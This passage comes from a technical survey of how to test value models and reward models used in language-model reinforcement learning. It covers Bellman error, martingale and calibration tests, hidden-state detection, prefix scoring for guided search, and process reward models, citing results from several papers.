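Fujimoto and colleagues illustrate this with a discount factor of 0.99. One value function is 100 too high in every state, so its Bellman error has size 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1. Another is too high or too low by 1 in each state, at random. The errors of its next states average out, so its Bellman error also has size 1, although its values are a hundred times closer to the truth. At this discount factor, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere between about 0.5 and 100. Without discounting, the first function would have no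 Bellman error until the end of the episode.

Missing data can also let a wrong value function pass. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if a dataset lacks even one relevant transition, infinitely many wrong value functions can satisfy the Bellman equation on the rest. Their simplest case has two states and no rewards, so both true values are zero. If the dataset contains only the transition from the first state to the second, and the discount factor is 0.99, a function can give the first state any value C and the second C/0.99 and have zero Bellman error on the data. Similarly, if every sampled answer to a hard text prompt reaches the length limit, a model can score all their prefixes 0.3 too high without producing any error on the recorded transitions.

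To see whether these problems occur in practice, the researchers trained value functions for simulated robots in five standard tasks. The robots and their policy behaved deterministically, so each TD error equalled the Bellman error and there was no sampling noise to remove. The experiments compared three training methods:

- Bellman residual minimisation reduces the squared TD error directly and adjusts both scores in each pair.
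- Fitted Q-evaluation holds the later score fixed as a target, adjusts the earlier one and updates the target from time to time.
- Monte Carlo training fits each score to the total reward that followed.

One experiment used data from a single complete run of 1,000 transitions, with none missing. The table gives the average absolute Bellman error, then the average absolute value error.

| Task | Bellman residual minimisation | Fitted Q-evaluation | Monte Carlo |
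|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.41 / 23.39 | 0.76 / 8.89 | 2.76 / 2.75 |
| Hopper | 0.07 / 5.54 | 0.12 / 1.13 | 0.36 / 0.50 |
| Walker2d | 0.16 / 8.87 | 0.16 / 1.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| Ant | 0.42 / 16.02 | 0.20 / 0.33 | 0.14 / 0.15 |
| Humanoid | 0.12 / 4.50 | 0.33 / 0.30 | 0.09 / 0.06 |

Bellman residual minimisation had the largest value error in every task. In the first three tasks, a tester who picked the method with the smallest Bellman error would have rejected Monte Carlo training, which was the most accurate. In Ant and Humanoid, a tester using the same rule would have picked the most accurate method.

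The mismatch between Bellman error and value error was more extreme when the data came from a noisier policy than the one being evaluated. In the Humanoid task, with a million transitions from the evaluated policy itself, Bellman residual minimisation had a mean squared Bellman error of 1.11 and a value error of 6% of the average true value. On the noisiest data, its Bellman error fell to 0.07 while its value error rose to 63%. Fitted Q-evaluation had a mean squared Bellman error of 484 on the same data but a value error of only 10%. _Q* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning_ (2020) had argued that iterative methods like fitted Q-evaluation do not keep the Bellman error small, contrary to a common belief.

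Bellman error was more useful for comparing value functions trained by the same method. On data from the policy itself, its correlation with value error was 0.74 to 0.99 for functions trained by Bellman residual minimisation. For fitted Q-evaluation, it was 0.72 to 0.81 in four tasks but only 0.11 in Humanoid. On data from a slightly noisier policy, the correlation for Bellman residual minimisation was negative in all five tasks. If the pattern carries over to language models, engineers could use Bellman error on fresh answers to compare checkpoints from one training run, but should not use it to rank models trained in different ways.

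Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*. They study how to choose among candidate value functions for the best possible policy using only recorded data. They prove that a small mean squared Bellman error guarantees accurate values if the tester estimates the error well and the data cover every state and action often enough. Having a good candidate in the set also helps. In a four-state example, they first compared only candidates with large Bellman errors. The one with the smallest error earned a return of 0.185, while the best candidate in the set earned 0.953. Once the set included candidates with small errors, the top choices were nearly optimal.

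Their method also avoids the double-sampling problem, because it needs only one continuation per state. They train a second model to predict the reward plus the discounted next score from the current state and action. The difference between this prediction and the original score estimates the Bellman error. They tested the method on four Atari games, with 100 value networks to choose from in each dataset. On a scale where 0% is the worst possible choice and 100% the best, the five networks it ranked highest averaged between 65% and 95%, depending on the game. Selecting by raw squared TD error scored between 47% and 87%. Their method did better but took almost a week per dataset on six A100 graphics processors.

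### Consistency and ordinary calibration

When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the true value of a prefix is the probability of success given everything written so far. *TPPO* (2026), which proposes a new form of value model for PPO, shows that this probability changes from token to token by Bayes' rule, provided that the continuation policy stays fixed:

V(next prefix) = V(prefix) × P(token given eventual success) / P(token).

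In the two-branch example, 80% of successful answers begin with A, compared with 60% of all answers. The value after A is therefore 0.60 × 0.80/0.60 = 0.80. Averaging the formula over all possible tokens gives back V(prefix), because the token probabilities given success add to one. Correct probabilities of success given the full prefix are therefore always consistent.

*TPPO* uses the same rule in log-odds, where each token adds a number. Step A adds ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.98, because 80% of successful answers and 30% of failed ones begin with it. Step B subtracts 1.25. The average change is 0.6 × 0.98 − 0.4 × 1.25, or about 0.09, rather than zero, so the consistency check still has to use probabilities.

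Calibration is a weaker requirement than a correct probability for every prefix. It only requires that, among all prefixes with the same score, the fraction that succeed equals that score. A model can be calibrated at every length and still be inconsistent. Suppose the first step is again A or B, and two more steps follow that don't change the chance of success. A model outputs the correct 0.8 or 0.3 after the first step, the base rate of 0.60 after the second, and the correct 0.8 or 0.3 again after the third. It is calibrated at each length, including after the second step, where all prefixes score 0.60 and 60% of them succeed. But its scores are inconsistent between the first and second steps, because a score of 0.8 always falls by 0.2 and a score of 0.3 always rises by 0.3.

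The average change is 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0, so the model passes a drift test. But regressing the change on the present score gives a slope of −1, the strongest possible sign that the model has discarded earlier information. A violation therefore proves that the model could have made better forecasts, if only by reusing its earlier ones, but not that its probabilities disagree with observed frequencies at any given length.

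Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, define a stricter form of calibration for sequences. When an outcome is either right or wrong, the share of answers that succeed among those with the same score history must equal their latest score. They prove that a sequence meets this condition exactly when it is a martingale and its last forecast is correct given the whole history of forecasts. The alternating model fails because answers scored 0.8 and then 0.6 succeed 80% of the time instead of 60%.

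This theorem states what a test can show about calibration without the true answers. If the scores form a martingale, any miscalibration in this strict sense must also be present in the last forecast. If they don't, the sequence is miscalibrated in this sense, however good the last forecast is.

Wilkinson and Ferro also use each forecast to generate an artificial outcome for the previous one. For a value model, the tester would toss a coin that lands heads with probability V(next prefix). If the scores are consistent, the coin lands heads for 70% of the prefixes that score 0.7. A temporal consistency test is thus a calibration test that uses the model's next score in place of the real outcome. For yes-or-no forecasts, comparing the scores directly works better because the coin only adds noise. The artificial outcomes are more useful for forecasts of a full distribution, such as tomorrow's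 rainfall.

### Bellman calibration

van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two ideas. A value function is Bellman calibrated if

E[reward + γ × V(next state) − V(state), given V(state)] = 0,

where γ is the discount factor. For an answer rewarded only at the end, without discounting, this means that prefixes with a score of 0.7 have an average next score of 0.7. Sorting prefixes into bands by score, as in the previous section, gives a rough test of this property. Full consistency requires a correct average at every prefix, which is hard to estimate because most prefixes occur only once. Bellman calibration only requires an average for each score.

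Bellman calibration is easy to satisfy. A model that gives every prefix in the two-branch example a score of 0.60 is perfectly Bellman calibrated but useless for choosing between A and B.

Bellman calibration does not even guarantee ordinary calibration. Suppose a model scores half of all prompts 0.6 and the other half 0.4. After one step, four fifths of the answers in each group score 0.5. The remaining fifth score 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, both correctly. The average next scores are 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4, so both groups of prompts pass. Suppose also that answers scoring 0.5 succeed 75% of the time in the first group and 25% of the time in the second. Across both groups, these answers succeed half the time, so they pass too. Yet prompts scoring 0.6 succeed 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 = 80% of the time, and those scoring 0.4 succeed only 20% of the time.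 The tester can detect this miscalibration by using the earlier score as an instrument, since the final outcomes of answers that went from 0.6 to 0.5 average 0.25 above their score of 0.5.

van der Laan and Kallus prove a bound that explains such cases:

value error ≤ √C/(1 − γ) × (calibration error + refinement error).

The errors are root-mean-square averages. Calibration error measures the gap between a score and the average next score among states with that score. Refinement error is the value error that would remain after replacing each score with the best possible number for it. In the example with two groups of prompts, a score of 0.5 covers prefixes worth 0.75 and prefixes worth 0.25, so any single number would leave an error of at least 0.25. The constant C is 1 if the policy keeps visiting states in the same proportions as in the test data, and can be much larger if the policy moves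 to states that are rare in the data.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99 and infinite without discounting, so the theorem does not directly cover most language-model training, which is undiscounted. The sum of Bellman errors suggests that the number of remaining steps would play a similar role in that setting.

To estimate calibration error from another policy's data, a tester could reweight the transitions, as described in the previous section, or train an auxiliary model to predict the result of each action. van der Laan and Kallus use both. If the reward comes only at the end and there is no discounting, their target for a step before the end is

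average prediction under the tested policy + weight × (V(next state) − prediction for the action taken).

The weight is the probability ratio used for reweighting. The bias of this target depends on the product of the errors in the weights and the predictions, so the target is unbiased if either the weights or the predictions are correct. Statisticians call this double robustness.

For each state, the researchers then multiply two differences: the state's target minus its score, and the average target for similar scores minus its score. The mean of these products estimates the squared calibration error. The researchers leave each state out of its own average, so the noise in its target is not squared. The two-sample method for squared Bellman errors avoids squaring noise in the same way.

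They also describe how to repair a miscalibrated value function without retraining it. Their algorithm, iterated Bellman calibration, learns a curve that converts old scores into new ones. It works as follows:

1. Sort the states into bins by their original scores.
2. For each transition, add the reward to the discounted new score of the next state, starting from the original scores.
3. Average these targets within each bin and make the average the new score for that bin.
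4. Repeat the second and third steps until the scores settle.

The bins can be fixed in advance or chosen by isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the original score rises. The researchers recommend choosing the bins once with isotonic regression and then keeping them fixed.

In simulations, recalibration reduced the mean squared value error by about 20% when training had stopped too early. When the reward had changed since training, it reduced the error by 37% with only 100 transitions under the new reward. In both cases, the models ranked states usefully before recalibration, but their values were on the wrong scale.

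The results were different for a better-trained model of Hopper, one of the simulated robots that Fujimoto and colleagues also used. Recalibration with the recommended method reduced the Bellman calibration error by 23%, but the mean squared Bellman error hardly changed, and the error in the estimated average return of each policy fell by only about 2%. Better Bellman calibration therefore did little for accuracy on this task. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper by the same researchers, extends the approach to the weights that correct for differences between policies.

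### Violations with other causes

A violation shows that the scores are not the true values for the policy and reward used in the test. The model may still have learnt everything that its training data and inputs allowed.

A value model's scores can be wrong because the continuation policy has changed since the model was trained. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) addresses this by including sample answers and their rewards in the value model's input. The samples show which answers earn high rewards and how the current policy reasons. Adding them made the scores much more accurate, which suggests that ordinary value models make some of their errors because they lack information about which policy will finish the answer and how it will be judged.

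Limited capacity can also cause violations. If a network is too small to tell step A from step B, the best score it can give both is 0.60, which is too low after A and too high after B. More training would not remove these errors. The training method influences where they occur. *Le Critique* (2026) trains value models to predict the final reward from every prefix. It avoids training on the model's own later scores, because errors in those scores would bias the result. The method never compares successive scores, so it does not directly reward consistency.

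How much harm the resulting errors do depends on how the scores are used. *Le Critique* notes that a wrong score makes training noisier but does not bias it if a token's advantage is the final reward minus the score of the prefix before the token. Wrong scores do bias training if the advantage is the change in score from one token to the next.

The third possible cause is hidden state, which is information that affects the outcome but is missing from the scorer's input. In text generation, the full prefix normally contains everything the policy has received. But the scorer's input may include only the last part of a long answer, or it may lack a system prompt or search result that the policy received.

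Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, propose a way to detect hidden state. It uses TD(λ), a family of training methods in which λ controls the target for each score. At λ = 0, the target is the next reward plus the next score. At λ = 1, it is the total reward that actually followed, and values in between mix the two. The lambda discrepancy is the size of the difference between the value functions that two settings of λ converge to:

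Λ = ‖Q(λ₁) − Q(λ₂)‖.

Here Q gives the expected reward for each action after each observation. The size can be a root-mean-square average over what the policy encounters.

One of their examples is a maze in which an agent sees a blue or red square, walks down a corridor and turns up or down at the end. The colour indicates the correct turn, but the agent sees only its current square and has no memory. Suppose it turns up two times in three, and a correct turn earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The start where up is correct is then worth 2/3 and the other 1/3. Training with λ = 1 learns these values from the outcomes. Training with λ = 0 learns the value of each start from the value of the corridor, which looks the same in both cases and is worth 1/2 on average. It therefore values both starts at 1/2, so the two methods differ by 1/6 at each start.

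Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is zero when the current observation contains everything relevant to the future. They also prove that if any policy produces a discrepancy, almost every policy does. The test can miss hidden state that does not affect the average values. In one of their environments, an agent sees two colours in turn, and the correct action depends on whether they match. Each colour alone has an expected reward of zero, so the discrepancy is zero for every policy. Giving the agent a single bit of memory, even one updated by a randomly chosen rule, almost always lets the test detect the hidden state.

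The theorems apply to value functions that have finished training, and a discrepancy measured earlier may only reflect unfinished learning. Still, when Allen and colleagues added the discrepancy to the loss of a PPO agent with memory during training, the agent earned higher rewards in all four large test environments.

### Consistency with the wrong reward

The most important limit concerns the reward itself. In practice, R often comes from a learned reward model and only approximates the quality that developers care about. The full error of a prefix score is then a sum of three parts:

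expected quality − V(prefix) = (E[V(finished)] − V(prefix)) + E[R − V(finished)] + E[quality − R].

The first part is the expected total of the Bellman errors, computed with the model's own score for the finished answer in place of the reward. Tests without an answer key can measure it. Measuring the second part also requires the rewards of finished answers, and this part is zero by definition when a reward model's own score is used as the final reward. No consistency test measures the third part.

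Suppose that, in the two-branch example, a learned reward gives 1 to every correct answer and also to wrong answers that sound convincing. Of the answers that begin with A, 80% are correct and the rest are wrong and unconvincing, so A has an expected reward of 0.8. Of the answers that begin with B, 30% are correct and 60% are wrong but convincing, so B has an expected reward of 0.9. The prompt's expected reward is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.84. A value model that outputs 0.84, 0.8 and 0.9 passes every test in the previous section, however many samples the tester draws. But a search program guided by these scores would choose B, and reinforcement learning would make B more common, even though A is much more likely to lead to a correct answer.

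van der Laan and Kallus point out that any value function satisfies the Bellman equation for some reward, namely

implied reward = V(state) − γ × average V(next state).

A consistency test checks whether the scores fit a particular reward, which the tester has to supply. For example, the overoptimistic model, which scores the prompt 0.75, would be correct if the first step earned a reward of 0.15.

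The same limit applies to training for consistency. In Nikulkov's method, one part of the loss pulls the score of each prefix towards the model's own score for the finished answer. The final score is a fixed target, so this part of the loss does not pull it towards the prefix scores. This helps preserve what the model has learnt from human preferences, including any mistakes. If the model overrates long finished answers, it will learn to overrate prefixes that are likely to become long, and its scores will still be consistent.

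## How ordinary reward models score unfinished answers

Many search programs use a reward model trained only on finished answers to score unfinished ones at every step. The information in these scores depends partly on the training loss and partly on what the network happens to learn.

### What the loss leaves open

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model can minimise the Bradley–Terry loss and still give unfinished answers arbitrary scores. They write the score of a finished answer as a sum of contributions from its tokens. Preference data constrain the total but not how it is divided among the tokens. In their example, the last token contributes the whole score and the others contribute zero. Such a model can rank finished answers perfectly, but a search program that uses it has no guidance until the last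 token.

The theorem shows that the loss allows arbitrary prefix scores, but training may not produce them. A network uses the same weights at every token, so what it learns about finished answers may carry over to unfinished ones. The same paper finds evidence of some carry-over when it tests ARGS, a search method that takes the most likely next tokens, scores each resulting prefix with an ordinary reward model and adds a multiple of the score to the token's log-probability. For summaries of Reddit posts, a separate reward model gave an average score of −0.11 without guidance and 1.57 with ARGS. Arbitrary prefix scores are unlikely to have produced such a gain. In English–German translation, however, ARGS lowered the standard quality score from 31.7 to 29.4, though each figure has an uncertainty of about 3.5.

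To constrain the prefix scores, Rashid and colleagues cut both answers in a preference pair to the same length and train the model to score the beginning of the preferred answer higher. With the same greedy token selection as ARGS, this training raised the average score of the summaries to 2.06. On a dialogue task, both methods averaged −0.97.

The researchers also prove that, for a model with enough data and capacity, the difference between two prefix scores becomes the log-odds that an answer starting with the first prefix will beat one starting with the second. This is a forecast on the log-odds scale, so even a perfect model of this kind can fail a temporal consistency check on its raw scores.

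### Score consistency

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, propose a different requirement, which they call score consistency. A reward model r satisfies it if, for any two answers y¹ and y² to a prompt x and for every length t,

r(x, y¹) ≥ r(x, y²) implies r(x, first t tokens of y¹) ≥ r(x, first t tokens of y²).

If one answer scores at least as high as another at the end, it must also score at least as high at every earlier length. If the answers differ in length, the shorter one is padded.

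They prove that a score-consistent model can guide a search to the answer it scores highest. Each prefix of that answer scores at least as high as any other prefix of the same length, so a search that always extends the highest-scoring prefix can reach the full answer. The proof doesn't account for ties. For answers of equal length, a model that scores every prefix zero is score-consistent, but the search can't use those scores to choose which prefix to extend.

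To test existing models, Xie and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired chatbot replies in which people marked the more helpful or less harmful one. They cut both replies to their first t tokens and computed the agreement rate:

AR(t) = share of pairs in which the beginning of the preferred reply scores strictly higher.

The agreement rate was 57% at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens. The researchers say a score-consistent model should reach 100%, and they conclude that existing reward models are not score-consistent.

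However, the agreement rate is an imperfect measure of score consistency because it uses the human choice instead of the model's own ranking of finished answers. A score-consistent model that disagreed with people about a quarter of the finished pairs could not have an agreement rate above 75% at any length. The strict inequality also counts two identical beginnings as a failure, although the definition of score consistency allows ties. This probably matters most at 5 tokens, because chatbot replies often open with the same words.

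Xie and colleagues also used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 in place of human judges to decide which beginning was better in itself. The reward models agreed with these judges on more than 65% of pairs at every length. But the judges chose the beginning of the human-preferred reply in fewer than 45% of pairs at 5 tokens, and in fewer than 65% at 50.

The researchers interpret this as a conflict between score consistency and human preference, and warn that training for score consistency alone could damage a model's grasp of meaning. A simpler explanation is that five tokens are seldom enough to tell which reply will turn out better. A rate below 45% also doesn't show that the judges did worse than guessing, because their instructions let them call identical beginnings a tie, and ties counted as failures.

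The gap between the two replies' scores also widened as the replies grew. UltraRM-13B, the largest reward model in the study, reached 63% of its maximum gap after 15 tokens, while the much smaller DeBERTa model reached about the same percentage of its own maximum after 35. A good forecaster's scores also spread out as information arrives, so the widening gap is not a sign of inconsistency.

### What a perfect forecaster would score

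The two-branch example shows how a perfect forecaster would do on this test. Take one successful and one failed answer at random, and score both after the first step. Step A scores 0.8 and step B scores 0.3. Of the successful answers, 80% began with A, compared with 30% of the failed ones. There are three possible results:

- The successful answer scores higher, with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.
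- Both answers began with the same step and have the same score, with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38.
- The failed answer scores higher, with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

The perfect forecaster has an agreement rate of 56%, about the same as the reward models at 5 tokens. The match is a coincidence, but it means a 57% rate isn't evidence of bad forecasts.

In the 6% of pairs where the failed answer scores higher, a promising start ended badly and an unpromising one ended well. The forecaster's scores of 0.8 and 0.3 were still correct, although the final scores were 0 and 1. Score consistency rules this out, but temporal consistency allows it because it constrains only the average.

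Score consistency can make it impossible to score early prefixes usefully. Suppose that the best and worst possible answers to a prompt begin with the same word. That word must score at least as high as the first word of any other answer, because the best answer is better than that answer, and no higher, because the worst answer is worse. All first words must therefore have the same score. Score consistency is much stronger than the martingale condition in this respect, but does not imply it. A model that scores every unfinished answer zero is score-consistent, but its scores are wrong on average whenever the expected final score is not zero.

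Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* that a search program should not use forecasts at all. In their example, one prefix leads with equal probability to an answer worth 6, the best possible, or to one worth −6. Another prefix always leads to an answer worth 4. A perfect forecaster scores the first prefix 0 and the second 4, so a search that follows its scores will miss the best answer.

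The researchers propose to score each prefix by its best completion instead:

V(prefix) = maximum of V(next prefix) over all possible next tokens.

The first prefix then scores 6. This is correct for a continuation policy that always finds the best next token, but it is 6 too high for the original language model. A consistency check that samples from that model would report a violation. The objection to forecasts is therefore about which continuation policy to assume. The best completion may be a sensible target if the search program will control every later token. But if the language model will finish the answer unaided, choosing the first prefix yields 0 on average instead of 4.

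The new method, FaRMA, produced summaries with an average score of 2.05, compared with 1.15 for controlled decoding, which trains its scorer on the average reward of rollouts. On dialogue, the scores were 1.80 and 1.24. FaRMA is also much faster because its network scores all possible next tokens at once. Because the two methods use different network designs, the comparison does not isolate the effect of using the maximum instead of the average.

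### Training on shortened answers

Xie and colleagues propose a remedy called SP-PRM, which turns an ordinary reward model into one that scores prefixes. Like the earlier method of training on shortened pairs, it assumes that the beginning of a preferred answer is preferable. It works as follows:

1. Cut each preference pair at several random lengths, about five on average.
2. Score both beginnings with a larger reward model, called the reference model, and discard the pair if the reference model favours the beginning of the rejected answer.
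3. Train on the remaining pairs, with more weight on those where the reference model sees a clear difference.

The weight is 1/H, where H is the entropy of the reference model's predicted preference. If the two beginnings have almost the same score, the predicted preference is close to 50:50 and the weight is about 1.44. If the scores differ by two points, the predicted probability is 0.88 and the weight is 2.74.

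The training increased the agreement rate only slightly, to above 55% at 5 tokens and about 65% at 50. Even a model trained on this task stayed far below 100%, which suggests that much of the shortfall comes from information missing from the prefixes rather than from a defect in ordinary reward models.

Xie and colleagues report that SP-PRM improved the text that search programs produced, with gains of 3.6% to 10.3% in GPT-4's evaluations across their tasks. The table gives results for HH-RLHF with a three-billion-parameter language model. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 judged the guided answer at least as good as an unguided one. The last column shows the results of leaving out the reference model and training on all shortened pairs equally.

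| Search method | Ordinary reward model | SP-PRM | SP-PRM without reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 56.3 | 57.0 | 46.0 |
| Token-level beam search | 61.7 | 62.3 | 56.0 |
| Chunk-level beam search | 68.0 | 74.3 | 64.7 |
| CARDS | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| Best-of-16 | 69.0 | 67.0 | 64.3 |
| Best-of-64 | 71.7 | 77.7 | 67.0 |

Beam search keeps several promising prefixes at a time and extends each, here by one token or by a 30-token chunk. CARDS generates a segment of text, scores it, and rejects it if the score is too low.

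Better prefix scores cannot explain all these gains. Best-of-64 scores only finished answers, yet its result rose by six points, one of the largest gains in the table. Unless that gain is noise, the extra training must also have changed how the model ranks finished answers.

Training for score consistency alone gave worse results than the ordinary reward model in five of the six rows. One answer about scrambled eggs ended with "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve." This supports the researchers' warning, though the training labels are probably the cause. Many preferred answers begin no better than rejected ones, so a model trained to tell the beginnings apart may learn accidental patterns.

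### Removing parts of the input

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies how scores for solutions to mathematics problems change when part of the input is missing. "Consistency" here means the coherence of the text, such as whether the steps fit together and match the question, not the consistency of forecasts over time.

They sampled 32 solutions to each problem in four datasets, ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad questions, and scored them with the process reward model Skywork-o1. They then rescored each solution without the question, without the first half of the steps, without the second half, or with only the final answer. In other tests, they replaced the question with a different one or changed its numbers.

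Removing the question changed the scores least. Removing the second half of the steps often changed them more than removing the first half, and leaving only the final answer changed them most. Changing the numbers in the question had a larger effect than removing the question, especially in school arithmetic. The rankings of solutions also stayed closest to the original when only the question was missing, and changed much more without the first half of the steps.

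Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent rather than whether it answers the question. Only their test of removing the second half of a solution is relevant to temporal consistency, since it leaves a prefix. The result does not establish a violation, because they measured the absolute change in score, which cannot show whether scores rose or fell on average.

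Their best-of-N experiments, which include an outcome reward model, are more informative about prefixes. A small language model wrote eight solutions per problem, and each scorer chose one. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over four datasets. Without a scorer, the language model got 24.8% right.

| What the scorer read | Outcome reward model | PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 35.2 | 33.0 |
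| Solution without the question | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Second half of the steps removed | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| First half of the steps removed | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Full solution with the wrong question | 24.0 | 23.2 |

When scoring only the first half of each solution, the outcome reward model kept 7.8 of its 10.4 points of improvement, or 75%. The process reward model (PRM) kept 60%, although it was designed to score partial solutions. An outcome reward model's scores for half-finished solutions can therefore be useful for ranking, at least in mathematics.

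In two studies, a reward model's scores for partial answers also correlated strongly with its scores for the whole answers. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between scores for the first 100 tokens and for whole answers. This figure is inflated because some answers were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) divided answers to 50 prompts into blocks and found a correlation with the final score of 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. If there were no ties, the share of answer pairs ranked in the same order as at the end rose from 71% to 92%.

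These results don't necessarily contradict the agreement rates of about 60%, or Nikulkov's finding that ordinary reward models picked the preferred answer only 48% to 60% of the time from the first half of each answer. The studies measure different things. A reward model's partial score may predict its own final score without predicting which answer a person will prefer. Correlations can also come from differences between prompts. If a reward model scores all answers to some prompts high and all answers to others low, its partial and final scores will be correlated even if it cannot rank the beginnings of two answers to the same prompt, which is what a search program needs it to do.

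### Value models that start as reward models

Reward models that weren't trained to score unfinished answers cause the clearest damage in PPO, where developers commonly start the value model as a copy of a reward model. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that this fails when a language model has to write long chains of reasoning. Soon after training began, the answers became much shorter and accuracy fell.

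The reward came from a program that checked only the final answer and did not favor short solutions, so it did not explain the shortening. The researchers therefore plotted the value model's scores and the resulting advantages by token position. Early tokens had low values and large positive advantages. According to them, a reward model gives the beginning of an answer a low score because it is incomplete.

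PPO usually computes the advantage of a token from several later TD errors:

advantage = δ₀ + λδ₁ + λ²δ₂ + …

Here δ₀ is the TD error at the token itself, δ₁ is the error at the next token, and λ is usually 0.95. Suppose the value rises by 0.001 at every token, whatever the language model writes. If we ignore the error when the reward arrives, a token far from the end has an advantage of about 0.001/(1 − 0.95) = 0.02. A token with only ten such errors left to add has an advantage of about 0.008. PPO therefore reinforces tokens for coming early in the answer. Yuan and colleagues argue that this pushes the language model towards short answers. A drift test would detect the fault before training began.

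Their remedy is to train the value model first. They keep the language model fixed, sample answers from it and fit the score of each prefix to the final reward. After this pretraining, the answers no longer became shorter. Accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose to 29.4%, from 5.6% with ordinary PPO.

A second change raised it to 41.9%. The researchers set λ to 1 for training the value model and kept 0.95 for the language model. With λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only about 0.006 in the training target of a prefix that stops 100 tokens before the end. The rest of the target comes from the value model's own scores, so errors in those scores can persist.

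Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *VAPO*, which tests a longer list of improvements to PPO. Ordinary PPO scored 5 on AIME 2024, and the full method scored 60. Removing only the value pretraining reduced the full method's score to 11. Both papers come from ByteDance and share several researchers, so this is not an independent replication, but the effect is very large.

Pretraining does more than remove the drift. In the first paper, the value model's loss fell quickly, then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast stage as adjusting the range of the scores and the slow stage as learning which tokens are helpful. The AIME score was 20.6% after 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% after 100, and 25.1% after 150. Temporal consistency alone therefore cannot explain the improvement in accuracy.

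### When a violation is a fault

Developers of ordinary reward models can reasonably object to a consistency check because they never trained the models to score unfinished answers. If a program uses only the scores of finished answers, as in best-of-N, inconsistent prefix scores do no harm, so a failed check is no reason to reject the model. A failed check is a concern when someone uses the prefix scores, and how serious it is depends on how they use them.

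A beam search compares prefixes of about the same length for the same prompt, so its ranking doesn't change if every score rises by the same amount as answers grow. The same drift distorts PPO, which uses changes in score, and can cause errors in a method like CARDS, which compares a score with a threshold. A model with no average drift may still rank prefixes badly, which would make the search unreliable.

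The search method also affects accuracy. Xie and colleagues tested a one-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics problems, and it solved 54.0% without guidance. Guiding it with an ordinary reward model lowered this to 45.5% under ARGS but raised it to 57.5% under chunk-level beam search. Using SP-PRM with ARGS brought the figure back up to 52.5%, still below the unguided result.

Prefix scores can also enter training unnoticed. If a training program cuts off answers at a length limit and sends them to a reward model, their final rewards are scores of unfinished answers.

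## Process reward models compared with sampled continuations

Developers train process reward models (PRMs) to score unfinished answers, so a lack of training on such answers cannot explain an inaccurate prefix score. Researchers can check these scores by comparing them with the success rates of continuations sampled from the same prefixes. This comparison is fair only if the score is meant to estimate the probability of success, and many PRMs are designed to measure something else.

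### Correct so far or likely to succeed

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team argue that a process reward model (PRM) judges whether the current step is correct, while a value model predicts whether the final answer will be correct.

Only the prediction of the finished answer's result should satisfy the martingale identity, because it concerns the same event at every step. The event behind a correctness score changes as the answer grows. After three steps the score measures whether the first three are sound, and after four, whether the first four are. Later steps can't remove an earlier error, so a perfect score stays at 1 until the first error and at 0 from then on.

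Suppose a PRM scores 1 until the first error and 0 from then on, and each new step has a 5% chance of introducing that error. A score of 1 then falls by 0.05 on average at the next step, a score of 0 stays at 0, and the average score after ten steps is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. A drift test would detect a fall at every step, and regressing the change on the current score would give a slope of −0.05, even though every score is correct. If the PRM is unsure and gives probabilities, they still cannot rise on average, because the first four steps can all be sound only if the first three are. A tester can therefore treat upward drift in such a PRM as a fault, but not downward drift. If a PRM judges each step in isolation, its scores may go from 1 to 0 and back to 1, so neither a rise nor a fall suggests a fault.

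The distinction blurs when developers use rollouts to label steps. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two usual formulas. If K of N rollouts reach the correct answer, then

soft label = K/N, and hard label = 1 if K is at least 1, otherwise 0.

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on labels from rollouts, a language model acting as judge, and human annotators. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones. They also used each PRM to select the best of eight answers to problems from seven benchmarks.

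| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd, a public dataset) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge (same data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

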